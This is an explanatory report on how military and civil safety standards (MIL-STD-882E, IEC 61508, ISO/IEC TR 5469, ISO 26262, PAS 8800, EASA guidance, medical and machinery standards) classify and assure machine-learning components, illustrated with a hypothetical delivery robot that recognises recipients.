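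A car involved in fewer injuries is probably also involved in fewer deaths, but this is inferred from how crashes happen, not from a measured death rate. A rare fault that caused few minor crashes but occasionally a very severe one would barely change the injury figures.

The comparison also measures whole cars, including their conventional safety systems, so it does not give the failure rate of any one network. As Zhao and colleagues point out, companies usually update their cars while the miles accumulate, so a total like this averages over several versions. An assessor could use it as evidence about the service as Waymo ran it, but would need further arguments to apply it to next year's software or a snowy city.

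### Giving the component an easier target

A learned component does not have to be as reliable as the system around it. Engineers can start with the mishap rate allowed for the whole system and work down a fault tree to find how reliable each part must be. Dong and colleagues describe such a procedure for their underwater vehicle. They use HAZOP to find the hazards, trace the chain of events from each cause to its consequence, combine the chains into a fault tree, and then adjust the probabilities of the basic failures until the risk at the top of the tree is tolerable.

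Suppose the authority responsible for the robot tolerates at most one wrong delivery in a million, and the robot meets a look-alike on one delivery in a thousand. The network can then be allowed to wrongly accept at most one look-alike in a thousand, since 0.001 × 0.001 is one in a million. By the 3/n rule, testers could show that it meets this limit with 3,000 error-free trials on look-alikes, whereas testing complete deliveries would take three million.

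Suppose the robot also requires a code from a device the recipient carries, and this check wrongly passes one look-alike in a hundred, perhaps because the recipient is standing nearby. The network can then be allowed to accept up to one look-alike in ten, and 30 trials without an error would be enough to show that it stays within that limit. The code check would need another 300 such trials.

The saving depends on the two checks failing independently. Two camera networks probably would not, since Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Pairing the network with the code check is better, because a person's face has no obvious effect on a radio signal. The calculation also assumes one look-alike per thousand deliveries, an estimate that testing the network cannot confirm.

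Someone has to choose the figure at the top of the tree. Dong and colleagues suggest requiring the underwater vehicle to match the divers and remote operators who now do the work, much as French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They found that a shortage of data on human performance could make this difficult, and they urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting it.

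### Reporting a weak estimate

Many assessors will base their estimate on a short test and several guesses, which a single number would hide. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend giving a range of probabilities and rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. An assessor might say that the chance of an error is between 25 and 50 per cent, instead of 40 per cent. To make the range easier to grasp, the paper compares it to coin tosses: the error is at least as likely as two heads in a row and no more likely than heads on a single toss.

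Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability. Three quarters of the time, the studies did not report how much their results might vary.

The rating is based on criteria that the risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed in 2009: reasonable assumptions, plenty of reliable data, agreement among experts, and an understanding of the processes involved. A weak rating is not a criticism of the assessor, because even a careful assessment of a new system may have little data. Such an assessment can still be better than one with more data but undisclosed methods.

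Assessors need to report the rating with the range, because 577 trials without a failure give the same range whether they were run on real streets or in a crude simulator. Assessors may still disagree about the rating, but requiring them to answer the same four questions can at least show where they differ.

Suppose testers show the robot's network 1,000 images of look-alikes and it wrongly accepts ten. The estimated error rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. Nobody has counted how often the robot meets a look-alike, so the assessor uses a best guess of between one delivery in 10,000 and one in 100. Multiplying the two low ends, then the two high ends, gives a chance of a wrong delivery between about one in two million and one in 5,500. The knowledge behind this range is weak, because the test images have synthetic backgrounds and the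 frequency of look-alikes is a guess.

That range runs from "improbable" into "remote" in the military standard's example bands, so the risk could be medium or serious. The network's error rate is uncertain by a factor of about four and the number of look-alikes by a factor of a hundred, so counting look-alikes along the route for a few weeks would narrow the estimate far more than testing another thousand images.

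## Rating software by its control over hazards

An estimate that ranges from one in two million to one in 5,500 is of limited use to the official who must accept the risk. The Department of Defense avoids likelihood estimates for software because most programs are specific to one application. Instead, it has assessors rate severity and the software's control over the hardware.

An assessor can judge both from the design, before anyone writes code or trains a network. The resulting rating determines how much analysis and testing the developers must do, and some of that work cannot be done on a neural network.

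### Categories, indices and tasks

MIL-STD-882E has five software control categories.

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no planned way for a person or another system to detect a problem and intervene safely |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately to prevent a mishap |
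| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection against each hazardous condition |
| 4 | Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety-related information |

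The assessor combines the category with the severity of the mishap to get a software criticality index.

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum set of analyses and tests for the software.

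| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, and in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | Not applicable |

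The Department of Defense warns that the grid of indices does not assess risk, although it looks like a risk matrix. An index of 1 means that a function needs the most scrutiny, not that it is likely to fail. Two networks that do the same job get the same index, even if one is right 99 per cent of the time and the other only half the time.

If the developers leave some of the work undone, the program manager can either pay for it or prepare a formal risk assessment, so that the proper authority can accept the risk at the level in the last column. The table therefore assigns a risk level to missing analysis, and nobody has to derive it from a probability.

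The standard describes each set of tasks in only one sentence. A briefing published by NDIA, the defence trade association, notes that the table doesn't detail the tasks or the evidence they should produce. Developers can find guidance in the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, who used an earlier edition, code analysis at index 1 includes modified condition/decision coverage or an equivalent test.

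### The delivery robot at index 1

Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gaps in the rating step itself. They think an assessor can determine the severity, the category and the index in the same way whether or not a function uses machine learning. Their worked table covers the tool that plans the robots' routes, but the definitions apply equally to the recognition network.

A delivery to the wrong person is catastrophic. If nobody is watching and nothing else checks the person's identity before the robot unfastens the package, the network is autonomous, so its index is 1.

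The developers must then analyse the code. Coverage testing examines the decisions in a program, but the code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition and contains few decisions. A tester could probably cover them all with a few images and learn almost nothing about which passers-by the network will mistake for the recipient.

That behaviour depends on the parameters the network learned in training. MIL-STD-882E defines software as both instructions and computer data, so a review that left out the parameters would arguably leave out most of the software. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that completing the full set of tasks for such a function would probably be impossible.

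Because the code analysis is incomplete, the software's contribution to the risk is rated high, and one of the most senior acquisition officials has to accept the risk. The program manager cannot solve this by spending more money. The estimate from testing and guesswork put the same risk at medium or serious. Better test results could improve that estimate but not the high rating, because they do not replace the missing analysis. The procedure is cautious, but developers who cannot complete the code analysis get no credit under it for testing their network well.

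### Two ways to lower the index

Nagy and Sivapragasam argue that, until better analysis techniques exist, the most effective approach is to make safety depend less on the learned component. Designers can do this by reducing either the severity of a potential mishap or the software's control over it.

Suppose the designers sealed the hazardous contents in a container that only the recipient could open, and the worst result of a wrong delivery became the loss of a $500,000 package. The severity would fall to marginal and the index to 3, even with an autonomous network. The developers would no longer have to analyse the design or the code. Reducing the severity only to critical would leave the index of an autonomous function at 1.

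Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend that developers first justify using machine learning for a function at all, and then justify how much autonomy they give it. The developers should document whether a person or conventional technology could check the function's decisions. If neither could, they should record its expected success rate, where the training data came from and whether an independent party will review them. Miller and Nagy (2021), in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, say that reviewing the code of a learned function is not practicable, so the way to avoid the review is to reduce the function's autonomy.

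The table applies the standard's definitions to three possible designs for the robot. The severity is catastrophic in each case.

| Design | Category | Index | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot unfastens the package as soon as the network recognises the recipient | 1 | 1 | High |
| A remote supervisor watches and has time to stop the robot | 2 | 1 | High |
| The robot cannot unfasten the package until independent checks confirm the recipient's identity | 3 | 2 | Serious |

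Only the third design avoids the code analysis. The difference between the second and third matters because "human oversight" could describe either. Miller and Nagy divide the robots' mission into 15 steps and ask at each step whether a person can observe the robot, predict what it will do and direct it. For recognising the recipient, they suggest a "human on the loop" who checks the identity as the robot sees it. That phrase usually means a supervisor who can intervene but doesn't have to approve every action. Such a supervisor would leave the index at 1. The robot would reach category 3 only if it had to wait for approval.

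They add that such a check may not be feasible in other systems, in which case the program may have to accept the risk.

### Does the safeguard justify less scrutiny?

The network will mistake the same people for the recipient after a check is added, but its developers will have less to prove. This can be reasonable because the assessment is meant to prevent mishaps, and a wrong answer from the network does no harm if the robot keeps the package fastened.

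Checking a code from the recipient's device would also shift the strictest analysis from a component that cannot undergo it to one that can. Under MIL-STD-882E, an item that mitigates a catastrophic hazard is itself safety-critical, so the software that checks the code would need its own rating and analysis. That software is an ordinary program that engineers can review line by line. The check would also help if the robots' timing went wrong and the recipient left after the first delivery, because the second robot would receive no code.

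The benefit depends on the check being independent in practice, which a category measures poorly. A second camera network might look independent on a diagram but share most of the first network's errors. If a person approves deliveries from the robot's own camera feed, the same rain and dirty lens obscure their view. The person may also stop paying attention, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. Unless the assessor demands evidence of how well a safeguard works, one that catches half of the errors can get the same category as one that catches nearly all.

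The definition of category 3 also calls for redundant, independent mechanisms for each defined hazardous condition, so a single code check is not enough. Nor does that check protect bystanders who are within reach when the robot correctly recognises the recipient, so that hazard needs its own protection. The definition does not cover hazards that nobody has identified.

The code check does not help with the network's other job, steering around people and obstacles. A separate proximity sensor that stops the robot would make the steering semi-autonomous. Under the standard's table, that gives the software a less critical index only if the worst possible collision is less than catastrophic. If a collision could kill someone, the index stays at 1, and the developers must still analyse code from which they can learn little.

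Even the work required at index 2, an analysis of the network's requirements, architecture and design, may not be possible. While preparing their study, Nagy and Sivapragasam listed questions from the people who would use the results. One was what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of a system when even its developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. If there is no good answer for design, the work at index 2 is incomplete too, and the risk is rated serious. The safeguard would then have lowered the risk by one level and let a less senior official sign for it, without making the required analysis possible.

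Developers can at least test a network, and every index from 1 to 4 requires testing. But the Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), which covers the testing and evaluation of AI-enabled systems, warns that results from particular tests are hard to generalise. This is partly because models are sensitive to small changes in input and developers change the systems rapidly.

### Tasks designed for machine learning

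Another approach is to keep the index and replace the tasks that do not work. The Navy's weapons safety office paid for two years of research on this, which used the delivery robots as its example. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, proposes that contractors deliver an AI development plan based on the results. (A CDRL is the list of documents that a contractor must supply.)

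The research produced fourteen tasks. In three of them, developers establish whether a function counts as AI, whether it needs to be AI, and how much autonomy it needs. Other tasks cover the training data, and include ranking the attributes that matter most for recognising each class of object and checking whether the data represent them properly. Developers must also set aside randomly selected test data before any of them can use it, state how well the function should perform when some inputs are missing, and count how often it confuses one class with another.

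In the slides that accompany the paper, Nagy assigns the tasks to five stages of development and defines five levels of confidence. The table shows how many tasks apply at each stage, though many apply at more than one.

| Level | Requirements | Architecture | Algorithm design | Code | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 6 | None | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | None | None | 5 |
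| 4 | 9 | None | None | None | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | None | None | None | None |

The pattern resembles that of MIL-STD-882E, which no longer requires code analysis from index 2 or design analysis from index 3. The main change is at the code stage, where four of the six tasks concern the training data or measured performance. The developers of the robot's network could do these four tasks, but they could not usefully analyse its code.

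The new tasks may not provide as much assurance as code analysis. Some set a requirement that a developer can fail to meet, such as a success rate with missing inputs, but many are discussions. One has developers explain how they know that they have enough good training data. This is a sensible question, but Nagy sets no standard for an acceptable answer, so a team could complete the task by writing down a poor one.

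The tasks may also suit some functions better than others. Nagy and Sivapragasam illustrated their analysis with the route planner, using a simple statistical classifier with 17 input attributes, five possible outputs and 15,000 training samples. Experts can rank 17 named attributes by importance. The recognition network receives thousands of pixels, none of which means much by itself, so its developers would first have to decide what to rank. The research shows that people can apply the tasks to an invented system, but not that the tasks find more faults or prevent more mishaps than the existing tasks do.

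Devoid and Middendorf (2024), of the engineering contractor A-P-T Research, describe a process with a similar emphasis in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*. They consider it a mistake to believe that an ordinary software safety program can cover AI components. Their process begins by setting a level of rigor, which determines how deeply to analyse the data, the model, the operating domain and the component's links with the rest of the system. They recommend that safety engineers trained in data analysis do this work, because software engineers may not know how to judge training data. They do not explain how to choose the level of rigor, so another team could not easily reproduce their ratings.

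Devoid and Middendorf attribute much of the difficulty to AI being nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Some systems are nondeterministic, but a trained recognition network normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. The robot's developers could repeat a test exactly and still not know how the network would respond to the next passer-by. Tasks designed only to find inconsistent outputs would miss this problem.

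Lange, who works at a Navy information warfare centre, and his colleagues suggest using the tasks to support decisions in the field. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) combines the tasks with AMLAS, a method for setting out a structured argument that a learned component is safe. A commander could then check whether the argument still holds in a new environment and whether the developers' work was rigorous enough for the mission. They leave open whether weak rigor would undermine the argument, but it presumably would wherever the argument relies on a task that the developers skipped or did badly.

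### What the Pentagon teaches and the Army is changing

The Pentagon has started teaching some of these ideas before including them in its standard. *Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes an online course, ENG 1410, for early- and mid-career engineers. One lesson covers an "AI/Machine Learning Safety Function Criticality Index". Another teaches students to identify evidence that developers have completed the level-of-rigor tasks for AI. A more advanced course was still in development in October 2024.

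The briefing names the index but does not define its levels. MIL-STD-882E contains no such index, so an engineer who learns it in the course cannot simply use it in place of the standard's table.

The Army's aviation and missile safety office is considering broader changes. Mutuel lists the parts of the office's software safety process that need adapting for AI, including how assessors determine the level of rigor, the criteria for severity and control, the handling of problem reports, and the criteria for changes to the design or software. The office has begun to update its software safety policy, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, accordingly.

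This conflicts with Nagy and Sivapragasam's finding that the rating step needs no change. Mutuel does not explain why she includes severity and control. One possible reason is that the degree of control is harder to determine when AI systems and people share decisions. Her office sorts AI systems into levels, from those that assist a person to those that make decisions nobody can override, and expects to assess systems at every level except the last. That still includes AI that acts unless somebody overrides it. Under MIL-STD-882E, the ability to override would not by itself change the index from 1 for a catastrophic hazard.

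Handling problem reports and changes deserves at least as much attention. Retraining a network to correct one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere, so the Army will need a rule for how much of the earlier work still counts.

### The status of MIL-STD-882F

The Pentagon has been trying to revise MIL-STD-882E for more than five years. Green (2023) reports in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that the Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. The draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The draft added AI to the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality matrix and index were unfinished.

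The following month, the department decided to set up a working group, which had to consider whether a civil standard could replace the military one. Federal agencies must use outside standards where lawful and practical. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the group identified 31 candidates and drew up ten essential requirements, including a compatible risk matrix and formal risk acceptance. Only one candidate, GEIA-STD-0010, seemed viable, and the group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and its language was not contractually binding.

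In March 2023, the council that oversees defence standards told the group to ask outside standards bodies whether they could meet the department's needs, and to list the failings of MIL-STD-882E. The group's technical members began the list in May and expected to need two or three months. The September 2023 amendment to the standard was intended to reduce harm to civilians in military operations. It did not settle these questions or add guidance on AI.

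By October 2024, the technical members had listed and prioritized the 62 gaps and suggested corrections. According to DeLuca and Vega, the group had scheduled six meetings between August and October to review them. The briefing does not include a count of the gaps that concern AI. The group had not yet sent its questions to the outside standards bodies, and it could still recommend revising, cancelling or partly replacing the standard. If the department keeps the standard, the Air Force will prepare MIL-STD-882F in stages and then decide what to leave for a further edition, MIL-STD-882G.

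MIL-STD-882F had apparently not appeared by spring 2026. A safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May still cites MIL-STD-882E with its 2023 amendment. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* describes the working group as updating MIL-STD-882E.

Programs can use different rules before the new edition comes out, because MIL-STD-882E already allows alternatives to its software tables if they are formally approved under the policy of the relevant military department or agency. The Navy, for example, could approve a version that replaces code analysis with tasks for machine learning. The robot's developers could then finish the work at index 1, and the risk would no longer be rated high simply because one task was impossible. Officials would need to set pass marks for the new tasks before approving such a version, since otherwise a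 program could avoid a high rating just by discussing its training data.

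## Classifying AI components in civil safety standards

Civil standards bodies also have to decide how much work a component needs when nobody can measure its failure rate. Their general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment in continuous use, the limit is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and tightens to one per 100 million hours at SIL 4. Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures and check it against that limit. For software, they follow a list of design and test methods that becomes stricter as the level rises.

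Many of those methods depend on a detailed specification and readable code. A standard for learned components therefore needs a different way to decide how much work is required, different evidence, and limits on the uses it covers. Each industry has made its own choices on these three points.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The broadest scheme is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which applies to any industry. As a technical report, it gives advice, not requirements. But Ladkin writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that courts and other outside organisations treat such documents as a guide to good practice.

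TR 5469 combines two ratings, one of which is the usage level. The usage level depends on how closely the AI is tied to a safety function. A safety function, such as an emergency stop, puts equipment into a safe state or keeps it there.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A camera network that stops a machine when it detects a person |
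| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A network that recommends a stop, which an operator must approve |
| B1 and B2 | A tool that engineers use to develop a safety-related system | A program that analyses test results |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect the system indirectly | A planner whose choices determine how often the emergency stop has to act |
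| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A display that engineers have isolated from the controls |

The technology class depends on how far existing safety standards can cover the AI. These standards are sufficient for Class I, which might be a system of hand-written rules. Class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough.

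*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) applies the scheme to a hypothetical ship that avoids collisions by itself. A neural network identifies objects in camera images, and the ship plans a safe course. Nobody supervises these decisions, so the usage level is A1. The network does not learn after deployment, and radar provides a second source of information, so the paper puts the network in Class II.

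A network that keeps learning at sea could be in Class III, and the advice is not to use such technology alone for a safety function. Suggested ways to lower the class are restricting learning in service, having a simpler system check the decisions, or adding a safe fallback. The class therefore depends partly on the rest of the ship, so two ships with the same network could get different classes if only one has radar.

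For Class II, developers must provide evidence at three stages: collecting data, training the model and producing outputs. At each stage they choose desirable properties, methods for achieving them and criteria for judging the result. In the ship example, one property of the training stage is that developers can specify what the network must learn. They list the types of object, weather and sea areas the data must cover, write rules for labelling, and have independent people check a random sample of the labels.

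These tasks are sensible, but Barker and colleagues set no pass marks for them. For example, they call for a minimum number of labellers without giving the number. Two teams could both complete the tasks and produce networks with very different error rates.

*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety, criticises the draft scheme for ignoring the risk from the system as a whole. The camera network of a large ship and that of a slow warehouse trolley could both be A1 and Class II, so an assessor who used only TR 5469's two ratings would miss the difference in risk. Barker and colleagues address this by considering the SIL as well as the level and class, and by requiring stricter evidence as the SIL rises.

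### A disputed placement

The boundary between levels C and D is hard to apply when an AI system advises people. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system designed for use while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate from the first sensor readings and forecasts where the gas will spread. Operators can then act before the gas is concentrated enough to burn, at which point a separate emergency shutdown triggers automatically.

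The AI forecaster is classified at level D because a conventional controller runs the shutdown and the forecaster cannot interfere with it. Existing safety measures are therefore sufficient, and the designers could even let the forecaster update itself in service.

This placement is questionable because the forecaster is meant to change what the operators do. Suppose operators now stop nine leaks in ten before the shutdown has to act. If reassuring but wrong forecasts reduced that to seven in ten, the shutdown would have to act three times as often and, with the same chance of failing each time, would fail three times as often. That is an indirect effect on safety, which fits level C better. Flehmig and colleagues display the uncertainty of each forecast and check the inputs for anomalies, which should both help. But they tested the forecasts on recorded releases in an experimental channel,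 not with operators deciding what to do.

### Ladkin's objection

TR 5469 describes AI as a combination of a model, which holds information, and an algorithm, which draws conclusions from the model and new inputs. Ladkin argues that this description does not fit adaptive control, one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that helped the pilot keep control when some control surfaces were unavailable.

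In Ladkin's diagram of such a system, sensors supply a model of the aircraft and its surroundings. The model passes a fixed set of information to the controller, which sends commands to the engines and control surfaces. The controller never queries the model, and it produces commands, whereas TR 5469 refers to predictions. The second difference matters less than it seems to because, as Ladkin acknowledges, TR 5469 gives predictions only as an example of an output.

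Ladkin's more serious point is that the guidance does not cover adaptive control systems. TR 5469 compares the algorithm to a software library, which has no safety role of its own and which engineers can often check under IEC 61508. In adaptive control, the corresponding part is a neural network, and a wrong command from it could crash the aircraft.

How far he is right depends on what counts as the model. He takes it to be the representation of the aircraft and its surroundings, but engineers could instead treat the controller's trained parameters as the model and the program that runs them as the algorithm. A controller with fixed parameters would then fit the description quite well, but one that learns in flight still would not, because its parameters soon differ from those engineers tested. ISO/IEC warn that continuously improving a model undermines its verification. The published text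 allows either reading, since it defines an AI model very broadly and does not define an algorithm.

### The unfinished successor

ISO and IEC are turning the advice into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. Developers are to use Part 1 together with existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3 will contain worked examples. BSI, the British standards body, says specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

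Michael Kindermann, who runs functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the group's direction in October 2025. In a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025), he complained that people put data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely. He wanted AI developers to manage their requirements and versions properly and to prove that their concept is valid.

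TS 22440 is not finished. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026) closed on 11 April 2026. The consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) was still teaching from a draft in June and warned that the content could change. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still listed TS 22440 as a committee draft. For now, developers can follow TR 5469 but have no TS 22440 requirements to comply with.

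### Cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctions. It replaces the software's failure rate with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Assessors rate how severe the harm would be (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard's table: a total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

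Suppose a car's network can miss a pedestrian on a city street. The harm could be fatal (S3), the car is often on such streets (E4), and nobody in a driverless car can intervene (C3), so the level is D. If an assessor assumed that nearly any driver could easily avoid the collision, C3 would become C1 and the level would fall to B, even though the network would be no better at detecting pedestrians. That assumption needs evidence, as the inattentive operator in Tempe showed.

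The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) in ISO 26262 determines which development and test methods engineers should use. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but not for software. A neural network that misses a pedestrian while working as trained has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) compares how standards cover five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation and poor robustness, and judges that ISO 26262 covers none of them.

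ISO 21448 was written for hazards that arise without a malfunction. According to Simkin (2021), the cause can be inadequate specification or inadequate performance. Engineers look for situations in which a car would behave dangerously, including ones nobody knows about yet, and try to make both known and unknown ones rarer. They set a criterion for acceptable risk and derive a validation target from it, such as a distance to drive without dangerous behaviour. This again raises the problem of showing by testing that dangerous behaviour is very rare. The standard applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings, so it does not cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

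ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers AI components that need no view of the road, such as an engine controller. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to another such component, a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The first step is to decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers and which need the new guidance.

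PAS 8800 has no rating scale of its own. ISO considered AI too varied, and too quick to change, for detailed requirements that would guarantee a low enough risk. Each project must instead build an assurance argument, a structured, evidence-based case that its AI is safe. The guidance covers the data set's life cycle, testing, safety analysis, monitoring in use, and approval after retraining. It leaves the vehicle's hazard analysis to the older standards. It does not exclude any type of AI by name, even when the AI is the safety mechanism.

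This approach suits learned components better than a fixed list of code reviews, because an argument can address the weaknesses of one network. But the result depends heavily on who judges the argument. A carmaker could present thin evidence in a well-organised case, and PAS 8800 sets no general pass mark that would expose it.

The 2024 edition may soon have a successor. In February 2026, ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) registered proposals for PAS 8800-1 (definitions and concepts) and PAS 8800-2 (general requirements).

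### Aviation

In their conference talk *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) argued that most of the car guidance would be useful in other industries. Aviation regulators are nevertheless developing their own, more restrictive rules.

Aircraft software already has a development assurance level from A to E, based on the worst effect of a failure. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. As in the military scheme, the level determines how much work developers must do, and nobody assigns the software a failure rate.

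The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps these levels and adds a rating for the AI's role. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), Level 1 AI assists a person and Level 2 AI works with a person as part of a team. EASA left Level 3, which covers more advanced automation, for later. Developers must provide "learning assurance", evidence that they defined the operating domain, collected data that represent it, controlled the training and verified the trained model. They must also show that people can understand the outputs well enough to do their task.

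The concept paper does not cover systems that keep learning in service. EASA also expects to limit the use of learned components at assurance levels A and B until it has more experience with them. These limits are much firmer than those for cars, where a learned component can be used at ASIL D if the argument for it is good enough. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026.

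The US Federal Aviation Administration is at an earlier stage. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which changes in use. The agency plans to start with lower-risk applications and build on that experience. The roadmap sets a direction but does not list what an applicant must do to get an aircraft approved.

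Industry groups are working on a more detailed process standard. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, list it as AS6983, alongside the work of EUROCAE WG-114, a European group that supports the certification of aircraft systems with AI. Both efforts address what an engineer must submit for approval, which the regulators' papers leave most open.

### Medical devices

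Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, under which each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The probability of harm combines the chance that a hazardous situation arises with the chance that it then leads to harm. For instance, a scanner's software may miss a tumour, but a doctor may still find it.

The probability that software will fail is hard to estimate, so IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to assume that it will. They then classify the software by the harm a failure could cause despite safeguards outside the software. Class A software cannot contribute to unacceptable harm, while a failure of Class C software could cause death or serious injury. A higher class requires more documentation and testing. As under the military scheme, a neural network's accuracy does not affect its class.

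In 2023, the US and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, under the number 34971. It keeps the existing process and adds problems to look for, including biased or incomplete data, users who trust the output too much, and systems that change after release. The manufacturer still has to estimate each risk, control it and justify what remains. Because the process is unchanged, the guidance is easy to adopt, but it sets no limit on how many errors are acceptable. ISO has since started a project to produce an international document on the subject, TS 24971-2.

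Medical regulators are also more open to change after approval. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to an AI model, how it will test them and what effects they might have. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The plan has to be specific, so it does not allow open-ended learning. It can help address the problem that each retraining produces a component nobody has assessed, because the manufacturer agrees on the tests before it knows the result.

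### Machinery

Machine builders have the narrowest guidance. ISO (2021) published TR 22100-5, which it lists as current, to show how machine learning fits into the ordinary risk assessment for machinery. The report does not introduce a new rating to replace a failure rate. The designer asks whether the learned function creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and whether the machine needs more protection than a conventional design would need.

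In the document's examples, as listed in its European adoption (CEN, 2022), machine learning has no safety implications in a packaging robot, a precision weedkiller sprayer or a machine that removes laser-cut parts, but it does in automated vehicles that drive around a site without fences to keep people away.

The document excludes the hardest cases: machine learning designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, and AI in safety systems, such as a sensor that detects people. It therefore covers a packaging robot that learns a better grip within a fixed area, but not a camera network that stops the robot when somebody enters that area.

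The exclusion of unpredictable effects is also not entirely clear. A designer can limit a robot arm's speed and the area it moves in, and a conventional controller can enforce both limits. But a network can still do something its developers didn't predict within those limits, such as choosing the wrong object to pick up. The limits protect people only if everything the machine could do within them is safe.

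The European Union's 2023 machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. ISO/TR 22100-5 does not cover these components, so that body will need another basis for its judgement.

### Objectives for autonomous systems

The delivery robot does not fit neatly into any of these industries. Its developers could use *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B), from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network. The guidance is meant for any industry and focuses on systems that use machine learning.

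*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* is built around objectives rather than classes or failure rates. Developers have to provide evidence that they have met objectives at three levels. The computation level covers the learned component and its hardware, the architecture level covers how the rest of the system tolerates that component's errors, and the platform level covers what the whole machine should and should not do. One architecture objective is that the system tolerates inputs unlike the training data. One platform objective is that somebody has defined acceptably safe behaviour.

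These two objectives would lead the robot's developers to plan for the reflection on a wet street and to decide how far bystanders must be from an open package. The wording occasionally includes terms such as "appropriate", and developers have to justify how they interpret them. They can also adjust the work to how critical the component is, which an appendix illustrates with two levels.

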